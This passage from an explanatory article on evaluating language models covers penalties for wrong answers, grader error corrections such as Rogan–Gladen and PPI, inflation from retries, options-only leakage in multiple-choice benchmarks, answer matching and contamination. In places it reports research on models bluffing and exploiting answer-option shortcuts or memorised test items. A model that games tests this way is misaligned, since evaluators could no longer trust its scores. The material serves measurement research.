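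| Model | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | **65** | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | **54** | **44** | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 46 | 42 | **29** |

Opus 5.5 has the most knowledge and the highest accuracy. Carbon overtakes it once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.6 points, and Argon overtakes Carbon at about 4 points. The replies are the same in every column, and only the penalty changes. The right-hand columns are somewhat unfair to Opus 5.5, because the models were told only that abstaining was better than being wrong. A model told that it would lose nine points for an error might have abstained more.

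### Telling the chatbot the price

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. They tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

In the first part of the experiment, the researchers didn't tell the models the scoring rule. They added a safeguard against bluffing, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. With the safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its score per 100 questions, with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, rose from 43 to 52. Accuracy also fell and the score also rose for the other three models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a safeguard that reduced errors in all four.

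Stating the rule helped even without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. But the models still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the safeguard and would have done better by abstaining every time. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, although the question included an instruction to answer only above that level of confidence. Stating the rule helps only as far as a model can judge its own chance of being right.

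The paper also reports that the safeguard improved scores under an open rubric with no penalty. That result is weak evidence about abstention, because here the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers when the answers disagreed, instead of abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. A model could learn to answer cautiously when given a scoring rule but keep bluffing in ordinary conversation, so evaluators still need tests without a stated rule. Grading answers in three categories also leaves no good place for a reply such as "I would guess 1912", which is useful to a reader who notices the hedge.

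Penalties for wrong answers suit some tasks better than others. Artificial Analysis (2025) defended them for factual questions but accepted that in programming an attempt that may fail can be useful. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while someone who asks when an event happened often has no quick way to check the answer.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change, because a few separate hallucination tests have little influence beside them. Artificial Analysis has begun to do some of this. It now runs the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline, as part of an index for models that make decisions. Its main Intelligence Index gives AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate a weight of 5%, half the weight of accuracy on the same questions.

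## What a grader's mistakes do to a score

Every scoring rule so far treats the grader's marks as correct, but graders make mistakes. Two numbers measure how often. Sensitivity, q1, is the share of right answers that the grader marks right. Specificity, q0, is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. The grader therefore marks a share 1 − q1 of the right answers wrong and a share 1 − q0 of the wrong answers right.

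Let θ be the chatbot's true accuracy. A share θ of its answers is right, and the grader accepts q1 of those. The remaining 1 − θ is wrong, and the grader accepts 1 − q0 of those. The score it reports is, on average,

p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ)

Take a lenient grader with q1 = 0.96 and q0 = 0.25, which accepts almost every right answer and three quarters of the wrong ones. A chatbot with a true accuracy of 50% scores 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 85.5%. One with a true accuracy of 70% scores 89.7%. The grader has inflated both scores and shrunk a 20-point gap to 4.2 points. Collecting the terms in θ shows where the gap went:

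p = (1 − q0) + (q0 + q1 − 1) × θ

With this grader, a chatbot that gets everything wrong scores 75%, and each extra point of true accuracy adds only 0.21 points to the score. The smaller gap is harder to detect. If each chatbot answers a separate set of questions, telling these two apart four times out of five takes about 90 questions each with a perfect grader and about 960 with the lenient one.

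A grader's mistakes don't change the ranking of the chatbots if q0 + q1 is above 1 and the grader's error rates are the same for every chatbot. Thakur and colleagues found that the crude "contains" rule ranked nine models almost exactly as people did (a rank correlation of 0.99), although it marked many individual answers differently.

Even a lenient grader can score a very good chatbot too low, because the chatbot gives few wrong answers to accept by mistake, so false rejects can outnumber false accepts. The two cancel when the chatbot's accuracy is θ = (1 − q0) ÷ (2 − q0 − q1), which is 94.9% for the lenient grader. Above that accuracy, the grader's scores are too low.

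A strict grader nearly always makes scores too low. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tests a model grader on 292 attempts to combine clashing edits to computer code. The grader accepted 64.6% of the good attempts and none of the bad ones, so its scores are about two thirds of the true accuracy and serve as lower bounds. The published rates imply that about 111 attempts were bad, and accepting none of 111 is still compatible with a false-accept rate of up to about 3%.

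### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A tester who knows q0 and q1 can solve the formula for the true accuracy:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1)

For the lenient grader, a score of 85.5% corrects to 0.105 ÷ 0.21, or 50%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, where the share of people who test positive differs from the share who are ill. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026).

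The correction works well when sensitivity and specificity are both high. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a model to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At those rates, a raw match rate of 5% corrects to about 2%, while 20% stays at 20%.

To find q0 and q1, the tester has trusted people mark a sample of answers that the grader has also marked. The share of the right answers that the grader accepted estimates q1, and the share of the wrong answers that it rejected estimates q0. Both estimates are uncertain, and so is the raw score. With n answers marked by the grader alone, and a human-marked sample of m1 right and m0 wrong answers, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

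[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Suppose the lenient grader marks 1,000 answers and people mark another 200, of which 100 are right and 100 wrong. The corrected accuracy is 50%, and the 95% interval extends 24 points on either side. If the grader marked a million answers, the interval would still extend 22 points on either side, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human-marked sample.

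Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that marked 90% of correct answers as correct (a sensitivity of 0.9) and 70% of wrong answers as wrong (a specificity of 0.7), at 21 levels of true accuracy. Ordinary confidence intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except near the level where the two kinds of mistakes cancel out. Intervals corrected for the grader's mistakes contained it about 95% of the time.

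They suggest that about 200 human marks are enough for an interval 10 points wide with this grader. That figure is for a raw score of 30%, which corrects to zero, so the lower half of the interval is cut off. At a raw score of 60%, which corrects to 50%, the formula requires about 640 human marks for the same width. If the tester ignored the grader and had people mark a random sample of the answers, about 380 marks would be enough.

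A tester who has human marks may be better off without the model grader. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, correcting for its mistakes can beat human marks alone only when both exceed about 85%. Just above that level, the correction helps only for chatbots with accuracy near 50%, but at 90% it helps for any accuracy between about 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues tried seven model graders on Chatbot Arena votes and found none good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

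Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models grade one another's answers to MMLU-Pro without the answer key. The correction would need fewer human marks than direct human marking in only 6 of the 56 pairings. In the best case, GPT-5.5 grading the small model Llama-3.1-8B, it would need about a third fewer. These figures are optimistic, because they were calculated as if the tester could choose how many right and wrong answers go into the human-marked sample. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, people have to mark about 1,000 answers to find 100 wrong ones.

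### When the correction misleads

The correction divides by q0 + q1 − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. As J approaches zero, small errors in the estimated rates cause large errors in the corrected accuracy. At zero, the score contains no information about accuracy.

Correcting a score for the grader's mistakes can also produce impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports one set of corrections that relied on a specificity estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model grader that found no defects in a batch of customer-service conversations where people confirmed 23. Rescaling the grader's count could not correct this error, because the count was zero.

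A more serious problem when comparing two chatbots is that the grader may be more easily persuaded by one's style than by the other's. Its error rates may then differ between them, which makes it unsafe to measure q0 and q1 once and reuse them for every chatbot, although doing so saves a lot of human marking. Lee and colleagues show that reuse is valid, even for chatbots of very different accuracy, provided that the grader's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong.

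Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, Gemma was more accurate, with 76.6% to Qwen's 71.8%. But the grader, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers and only 75% of Gemma's, so the raw scores put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points. Fiedler then corrected both scores with the rates measured on Qwen's answers. Using the same rates for both models divides the raw gap by J, which was 0.38, so Qwen's false lead grew to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false lead, but the interval for the gap was then very wide, from 64 points in Qwen's favour to 53 in Gemma's.

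The grader in this experiment had a harder task than most because it had no answer key and had to judge, with the final letter hidden, whether the written reasoning led to the correct option. Some of its "false rejects" may have been fair, since bad reasoning can end on the right letter. A grader that compares short answers with a key has less opportunity to favour one model's style, but a tester still has to check that it doesn't.

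Fiedler recommends reporting q0, q1 and J for each model, and treating a clear difference in J between models as a warning against using shared rates. Finding no clear difference is only weak evidence that shared rates are safe. On the mathematics questions, the two models were 0.3 points apart and the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

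### More efficient estimators

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the human marks only to estimate the grader's error rates. If people marked a random sample of the chatbot's answers, those marks also measure its accuracy directly. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the correction with methods that use the marks for both purposes.

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, measures how far the grader's score exceeds the human score on the sample, and subtracts the excess from the grader's score on the other answers. If the lenient grader accepts 85.5% of a sample in which people find 50% right, the excess is 35.5 points. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human score instead:

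estimate = human score on the sample + λ × (grader's score on the other answers − grader's score on the sample)

The tester chooses λ to make the variance as small as possible. Setting λ to 1 gives PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. A third method estimates how often the answers the grader accepted are right and how often the ones it rejected are right, then averages those rates over all the answers. Chen and colleagues prove that for right-or-wrong marks this method matches PPI++ on large samples, and that no standard method has a lower variance.

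The table applies their formulas to the lenient grader, assuming 200 answers marked by humans, 1,000 more marked only by the grader, and a true accuracy of 50%.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±24 points |
| PPI | ±7.5 points |
| Human marks alone | ±6.9 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±6.7 points |

PPI++ avoids the damage that a bad grader does to the Rogan–Gladen correction, but it gains little information from one. This also held for real votes on Chatbot Arena, where Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. They used 41 to 49 human votes per pair of models and model graders for the rest. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The ordinary formula would have given intervals of 23 to 26 points from the human votes alone, so the model graders added nothing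 useful.

These methods need a new human-marked sample for each chatbot. If the sample comes from a chatbot with a different accuracy, PPI is biased even when the grader's error rates are the same for both. A tester could choose λ to remove that bias, but Fiedler shows that λ must then equal 1 ÷ J, which makes PPI++ the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction. All the methods assume that the human marks are right.

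### Why percent agreement flatters a lenient grader

Developers often defend a model grader by reporting how often it agrees with people. That figure depends on the answers as well as the grader:

agreement = q1 × θ + q0 × (1 − θ)

When 90% of the answers are right, a grader that accepts every answer matches human graders 90% of the time. The lenient grader from the earlier examples matches them 88.9% of the time on the same set, but only 60.5% of the time when half the answers are right. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy. GPT-5.5 had answered 81% of the questions correctly, so a grader that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

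Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi try to subtract the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. Both have the form

(agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi measure how well a grader agrees with people, corrected for chance. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the grader accepts a share a of the answers and people accept a share b, kappa takes chance agreement to be a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b), which is the agreement expected if each accepted answers at random at their own rate. Pi assumes that both accept at the average rate c = (a + b)/2, so chance agreement is c² + (1 − c)². Pi equals kappa when the grader and the people accept the same share of the answers, and is lower otherwise.

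The table compares three graders on the same 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong.

| Grader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score given | Agreement | Kappa | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 900 | 100 | 100% | 90% | 0 | −0.05 |
| Lenient | 864 | 75 | 93.9% | 88.9% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Balanced (q0 = q1 = 0.9) | 810 | 10 | 82% | 90% | 0.59 | 0.58 |

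The three graders have nearly the same agreement, but kappa and pi are clearly highest for the balanced grader. The lenient grader's score is still closer to the true 90%, but only by luck, because its mistakes nearly cancel out when 90% of the answers are right. If half the answers were right, the balanced grader would give a score of exactly 50% and the lenient one 85.5%.

High average agreement can also hide large errors for particular chatbots. A grader's score for one chatbot can't differ from the human score by more than the share of that chatbot's marks on which they disagree, but that share can be well above the average. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, had DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 mark 3,000 answers from many versions of the models. The two graders agreed on 91.6% of the marks, with a kappa of 0.76, yet switching from DeepSeek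 to Claude, the more lenient grader, raised the versions' scores by 4 to 15 points. The switch didn't reverse any of the study's significant comparisons between versions.

A grader's agreement on one kind of material is also a poor guide to its agreement on another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model graders on choosing the better of two replies. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, but ranked 20th on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct choices.

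Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers fall into one category. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), ratings of how well a model had written legal summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time, yet kappa was −0.11. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports two other measures, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. But for right-or-wrong marks, these again give high scores to the grader in the table that accepts everything, which gets 0.80 on PABAK and 0.89 on AC1. A sample with few wrong answers gives little evidence of whether the grader can recognise one, whichever statistic the tester uses. It is better to add more wrong answers and report sensitivity and specificity separately, as later sections do for model and human graders.

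### Retrying until the grader says yes

A small false-accept rate becomes a large one if the chatbot may try again after each rejection. Suppose the grader accepts any wrong answer with probability f, which is 1 − q0. It rejects one wrong attempt with probability 1 − f, and k independent wrong attempts in a row with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance that a wrong answer gets through is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

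| False-accept rate | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 25% | 25% | 58% | 94% |

These are the scores of a chatbot that never gives a right answer. For a chatbot that is sometimes right, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a formula that separates real successes from false ones. On a single question, let θ be the chance that an attempt is right, q1 the chance that the grader accepts a right answer, f the chance that it accepts a wrong one, and p the overall chance that it accepts an attempt. The grader accepts an answer within N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the accepted answer is right with probability q1 × θ ÷ p. For example, if θ is 30%, q1 is 96% and f is 10%, allowing ten attempts raises the reported score from 36% to 99%, but only 79% of the final answers are right.

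Even that 79% does not measure the chatbot's own accuracy, because the grader chose which answer to keep. If the grader has the answer key, each rejection reveals to the chatbot that its last answer was wrong. On a four-option question, a chatbot that guesses without repeating an option is certain to be right by the fourth attempt, even with a perfect grader. A 2023 paper that credited GPT-4 with a perfect score on questions from MIT's curriculum relied on retries of this kind.

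Attempts are often not independent, as the formula assumes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were each accepted by at least six of eight model graders. If false accepts are concentrated on certain questions, using the average false-accept rate f in the formula overstates the inflation. If, at the extreme, the grader accepts every wrong answer on a tenth of the questions and none on the rest, a chatbot that is always wrong scores 10% however many times it tries.

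Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on programming tasks. They generated at least 200 programs per task with each model, kept those that passed the standard tests of the HumanEval benchmark, and ran them through a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models had a higher share of programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. For several of these models, even unlimited retries could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero. If the researchers had also used the standard tests to score the programs, every program they kept would have counted as correct.

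## Tests of multiple-choice questions with the question removed

Multiple-choice tests are easy to mark, but the options can give the answer away. To measure how much they reveal, researchers show a model the options without the question and see how far it beats chance. A score well above chance must come from something in the options or from memory of the test.

The simplest version of this test uses an ordinary prompt. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the options from three benchmarks, along with some solved examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common letter. Memorisation did not seem to be the main reason. When the models saw the question with blank or identical options, so that only a model that had memorised the right letter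 could do well, their scores were close to or below that baseline.

A model may miss clues in the answer options unless it is trained to find them, so Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They used each benchmark's training set, or half of its test set if it had no training set, and scored the model only on questions held back from training.

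The table includes three benchmarks not described earlier. SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions in 285 subjects, MMMU-Pro has questions about images (which the model was not shown either), and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The last column is corrected for guessing, so random guessing would score 0% on average.

| Benchmark | Chance | Score from the options alone | Corrected for guessing |
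|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

### What the options give away

Some clues are easy to see. One MMLU-Pro question asks which cell components bacteria lack. The correct option lists six components, and the other nine list three each. Another asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen expands. The correct option is a plain 0, and the other nine are figures in joules per kelvin.

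The best-known clue is that the right answer is the odd one out, a flaw in the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. One question asks what happens if you stare at your handsome reflection in a lake. In two of the wrong options you fall in, in another you drown, and the right one is the only option in which nothing happens. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) calculated that a few simple rules of this kind could score 79.6% with the question hidden.

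The benchmark's makers explain the cause in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. They designed the test for free-form answers and wrote many reference answers as paraphrases of one another so that graders would recognise more replies. As a result, several wrong options in the multiple-choice version mean nearly the same thing. This mattered less when testers scored each option separately by the probability a model gave it, but later testers showed all the options at once. The makers responded with a version that has one right and one wrong option per question. With only two options, neither can be the odd one out, but Chandak's trained model still got 83%, so right and wrong answers must also differ in other ways.

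Models tend to find the right answer without the question more often when a model wrote the options. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write most of its extra wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues got their highest score on any version of MMLU, 61%, from a replica in which a model had written everything. *SUREON* (2026), a benchmark of questions about surgical videos, describes how this happens. Its right answers came from transcripts of the videos, while a model made up the wrong ones from general knowledge, so the wrong ones were shorter and vaguer. They also shared the model's typical phrasing, which another model can learn to recognise.

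Training raised Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro's options alone from 23% to 41%. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, prompted 27 models without special training. Most gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's, after allowing for the number of options, which is the reverse of Chandak's result. This is probably because the clues in MMLU-Pro are mostly one model's writing habits, which a classifier learns from thousands of examples but an ordinary chatbot has not been trained to recognize.

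Wrong options written by models can also turn out to be right. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, used model graders to audit 12 benchmarks and some revised versions. The share of questions flagged for having more than one right option rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro, and the share flagged for implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%. In one question about an element's change in atomic number, the answer marked correct is "zero", and a model had added "does not change" as a wrong option.

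### Whether chatbots use the shortcuts

An options-only test shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a chatbot uses it when it can read the question. When Gemma 3 27B was given the entropy question with all its options, it calculated 2.88 J/K and chose the nearest figure, 3.2 J/K. It had tried to solve the problem, but it counted only the entropy of the gas and left out the surroundings, so it missed the correct answer, a plain 0.

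In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested whether models answer from the choices alone. They searched six benchmarks of science and common sense for pairs of questions in which the right answer to each was a wrong option for the other. They then gave both questions only those two answers as options, such as "the sun" and "the rain". A model that ignores the question must pick the same option both times, so it gets exactly one right and cannot beat 50%.

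None of the 12 models dropped much in the ranking on these 820 questions, as a model should have if it owed its high rank to shortcuts. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the number of solved examples in the prompt. This is good evidence that shortcuts did not decide the ranking. It is weaker evidence about the scores, because a shortcut that helped every model equally would leave the ranking unchanged. The result also may not hold for stronger models, which can infer more from a list of options than these open models from 2023 and 2024.

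GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science, with the questions hidden. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read the reasoning that several models wrote before answering and found some of it shallow (*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, 2025). One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because the other options belong in a kitchen. When the researchers changed the engine to a gas stove, the model picked the bottle.

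More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model then picked the right option, and 9% when it did not. Balepur and colleagues regard guessing the question as a skill, not a flaw. The *BenchMarker* audit therefore counts a shortcut only if the models pick the right option but guess the wrong question. By that rule, the share of TruthfulQA questions with a shortcut falls from 83% to 6%. Removing the questions with shortcuts from all 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models.

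The 6% may be too low. The same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, so a model that seems to work out a question from its options may be remembering it. Even if a model does have this ability, it doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot a question without giving options. Whether relying on it counts as a flaw depends on whether the score is meant to measure what a model knows or how well it will answer people.

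### Why cleaning the options is hard

If the leaks are concentrated in certain questions, a benchmark's makers can remove those questions. *Judging by the Cover* did this with the two-option version of TruthfulQA, dropping pairs until a program using only surface features scored close to chance. This left 476 of 790 pairs and largely preserved the ranking of 14 open models.

A benchmark filtered to stop one model from answering without the question may still let another do so. GoldenSwag is a version of HellaSwag, a common-sense test with four options, filtered to keep questions that models found harder to answer from the options alone. Chandak's team found that their trained model, without seeing the questions, scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

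Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested whether models could choose the right answer from the options alone, using 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal-court judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given each set of options in eight random orders and scored 38% overall. Ovcharov then removed every question that Haiku got right at least five times out of eight. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20%, below the 25% expected by chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, also from the options alone.

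A model can also score above chance without the question by favoring one letter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29%, but it answered A to 92% of the questions, and A is the most common right answer. Ovcharov corrected for this by putting the right option in each of the four positions in turn. A model that chooses by position alone then averages exactly 25%, and anything above that comes from the options' content. Four of the 18 models scored well above chance, led by GPT-5.6 at 26.5 points above and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 24. The other 14 were within about 3 points of chance.

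The strong models were probably not using clues like length, since always picking the longest option scores only 28%. One question asks what a child under 14 may do without a guardian. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions" and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code will recognise the first phrase as real law. So the leak partly reflects legal knowledge, though not the ability to apply it to a question. The leak disappeared on LEXam, another law benchmark, where the options look like "i and iii" and mean nothing without the question.

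### Letting the model answer freely

A more direct solution is to remove the options and keep the question. The model writes its own answer, and a second model decides whether it means the same as the reference answer, which is the text of the original correct option. Chandak and colleagues call this answer matching.

The first test used the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a rule-based program can check. Qwen2.5-7B gave free-form answers to the problems, and the program's marks served as the ground truth. The table shows how well other methods agreed with those marks, measured by Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement.

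| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 grading free answers without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matching free answers to the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching free answers to the reference answer | 0.98 |

The small matcher did far better than a grader almost 400 times its size that had to judge answers without the key. Of the errors in multiple-choice grading, 85% were false accepts, where the model picked the right option for a problem that it got wrong when it had to answer without options. Judging each option separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but its pi of 0.43 indicates that it often gave credit on the wrong problems.

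The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice. The matchers marked the same replies that the program had marked, while the multiple-choice score came from a fresh attempt at each problem. A model that gets a problem right on some attempts and wrong on others can receive different marks on the two attempts, which lowers pi under any format. But this inconsistency would produce errors in both directions, so it cannot easily explain why so many were false accepts.

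There is no program to check answers in ordinary prose, so two of the researchers compared about 800 replies to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to GPQA Diamond questions with the reference answers by hand. They kept only questions that made sense without options and had one right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. On those questions, recent matchers, the models that judge whether a reply matches the reference answer, agreed with a person about as closely as the two people agreed with each other.

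Scores fell sharply without the options. On GPQA Diamond, models lost more than 20 points and the best scored about 60%. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the rankings, while R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. With 126 GPQA Diamond questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is 4.5 points, so small changes there are weak evidence of a real difference. However, the researchers found some of the ranking changes statistically significant. Switching among three matchers caused no significant changes.

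Averaged over 17 models, matching cost no more in total than multiple choice, because the models wrote longer replies when they had options. They often solved the problem, found that their answer was not on the list and started again.

### When matching fails

Matching needs a question with one right answer. If a question has several and the key lists only one, a matcher will reject good replies. Matching does not suit translations, summaries, proofs or computer programs, where acceptable answers can look very different from the reference.

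Many multiple-choice questions are also unclear without their options. Some ask "Which of the following is correct?", and others leave the reader unsure how specific the answer should be. A first filter cut MMLU-Pro from about 12,000 questions to 5,500, and people then rejected over a third of the sample they checked, so only about 30% of the benchmark may be suitable for free-answer testing. The remaining questions lean towards science and engineering, with far fewer in law, history and psychology, so a free-answer score on them covers a different mix of subjects from a score on the full benchmark.

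A reference answer copied from a multiple-choice option can be too narrow. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of video benchmarks, warns that a model may identify the right event but lose credit for describing it in different words. This makes free answers look worse than they are and exaggerates the advantage of multiple choice. Deliberate attempts to fool matchers, the models that compare free answers with the reference, have had less effect. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaming the Answer Matcher* that vague, wordy or contradictory replies generally did not raise scores, although one very small matcher gave inflated marks.

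### The case for keeping multiple choice

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that six chatbots scored 86.9% on news questions with five answer options and 70% to 71% on the same questions without options. Part of this gap comes from guessing, which testers can subtract. A chatbot that knew 70% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would score 76% with options. The chatbots may have gained the other 11 points or so by ruling out some of the options or recognising answers they could not recall.

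Recognizing a right answer is often easier than recalling it. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, reused models' wrong answers as wrong options in multiple-choice questions. All the reasoning models (models that write out long reasoning before they answer) could reject their own mistakes. Ruling out a wrong answer takes knowledge, so a multiple-choice score does measure something, but it can miss partial knowledge. In a pilot for *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial understanding in video, GPT-5.4 scored 55.5% with options. Without them it scored 45%, but another 20% of its answers were partly right.

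Raman and colleagues recommend keeping multiple choice but having models reason before they see the options. In their experiments, models above about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered freely. Some of that gap may exist because a strict program marked the free answers and rejected correct ones. When models had to reason first and then choose a letter immediately, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to their free-answer scores. This method works worst for reasoning models, which cannot choose a letter without reasoning again with the options in view.

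*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that keeps the options but makes them harder to eliminate. The options from several questions about the same passage go into one list, and the model must match each question with its answer. With five four-option questions, the list has 20 entries, and the chance of guessing all five answers falls from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1.9 million. A program can still mark the result exactly, and nobody has to write new questions.

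A model that recognises the right answer should not score lower in the new format, so Eltahir and colleagues treat any drop as credit that the old format gave for eliminating options. On QuALITY, a reading test, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, while the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. When the team instead filled the list with answers from unrelated passages, no text model scored below its ordinary result, so the length of the list did not cause the drops. On the four text benchmarks in the main comparison, model rankings under the two formats correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. Most models kept their place, but on QuALITY gpt-oss-120b went from 3.5 points ahead of Gemma 3 12B to about 2 points behind. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the drops may be different for chatbots in normal use.

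## Tests with new or altered questions

Removing the options stops a model from using shortcuts, but it can still remember the answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of some kind of problem and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions in a test, easy and hard alike. It gets that fifth right, plus 60% of the rest, and scores 68%. On new problems of the same kind it would still score 60%. With a true accuracy a and a memorised share c,

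score = c + (1 − c) × a

Contamination adds c × (1 − a) to the score, where c is the share of questions the model has memorised and a is its true accuracy. The increase is smaller for stronger models. Memorising a fifth of the questions adds 8 percentage points if the true accuracy is 60% and 1 point if it is 95%.

### Why searching the training data is not enough

Searching the training data for the test questions is an unreliable way to check whether a chatbot has already seen them. Most developers don't publish their data, and a search for matching text misses anything reworded. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists what can remain after a developer deletes the exact questions: paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions of the problems and text that other models wrote.

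In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", training examples that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, both programming tests. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. One of Olmo 3's training sets even contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles.

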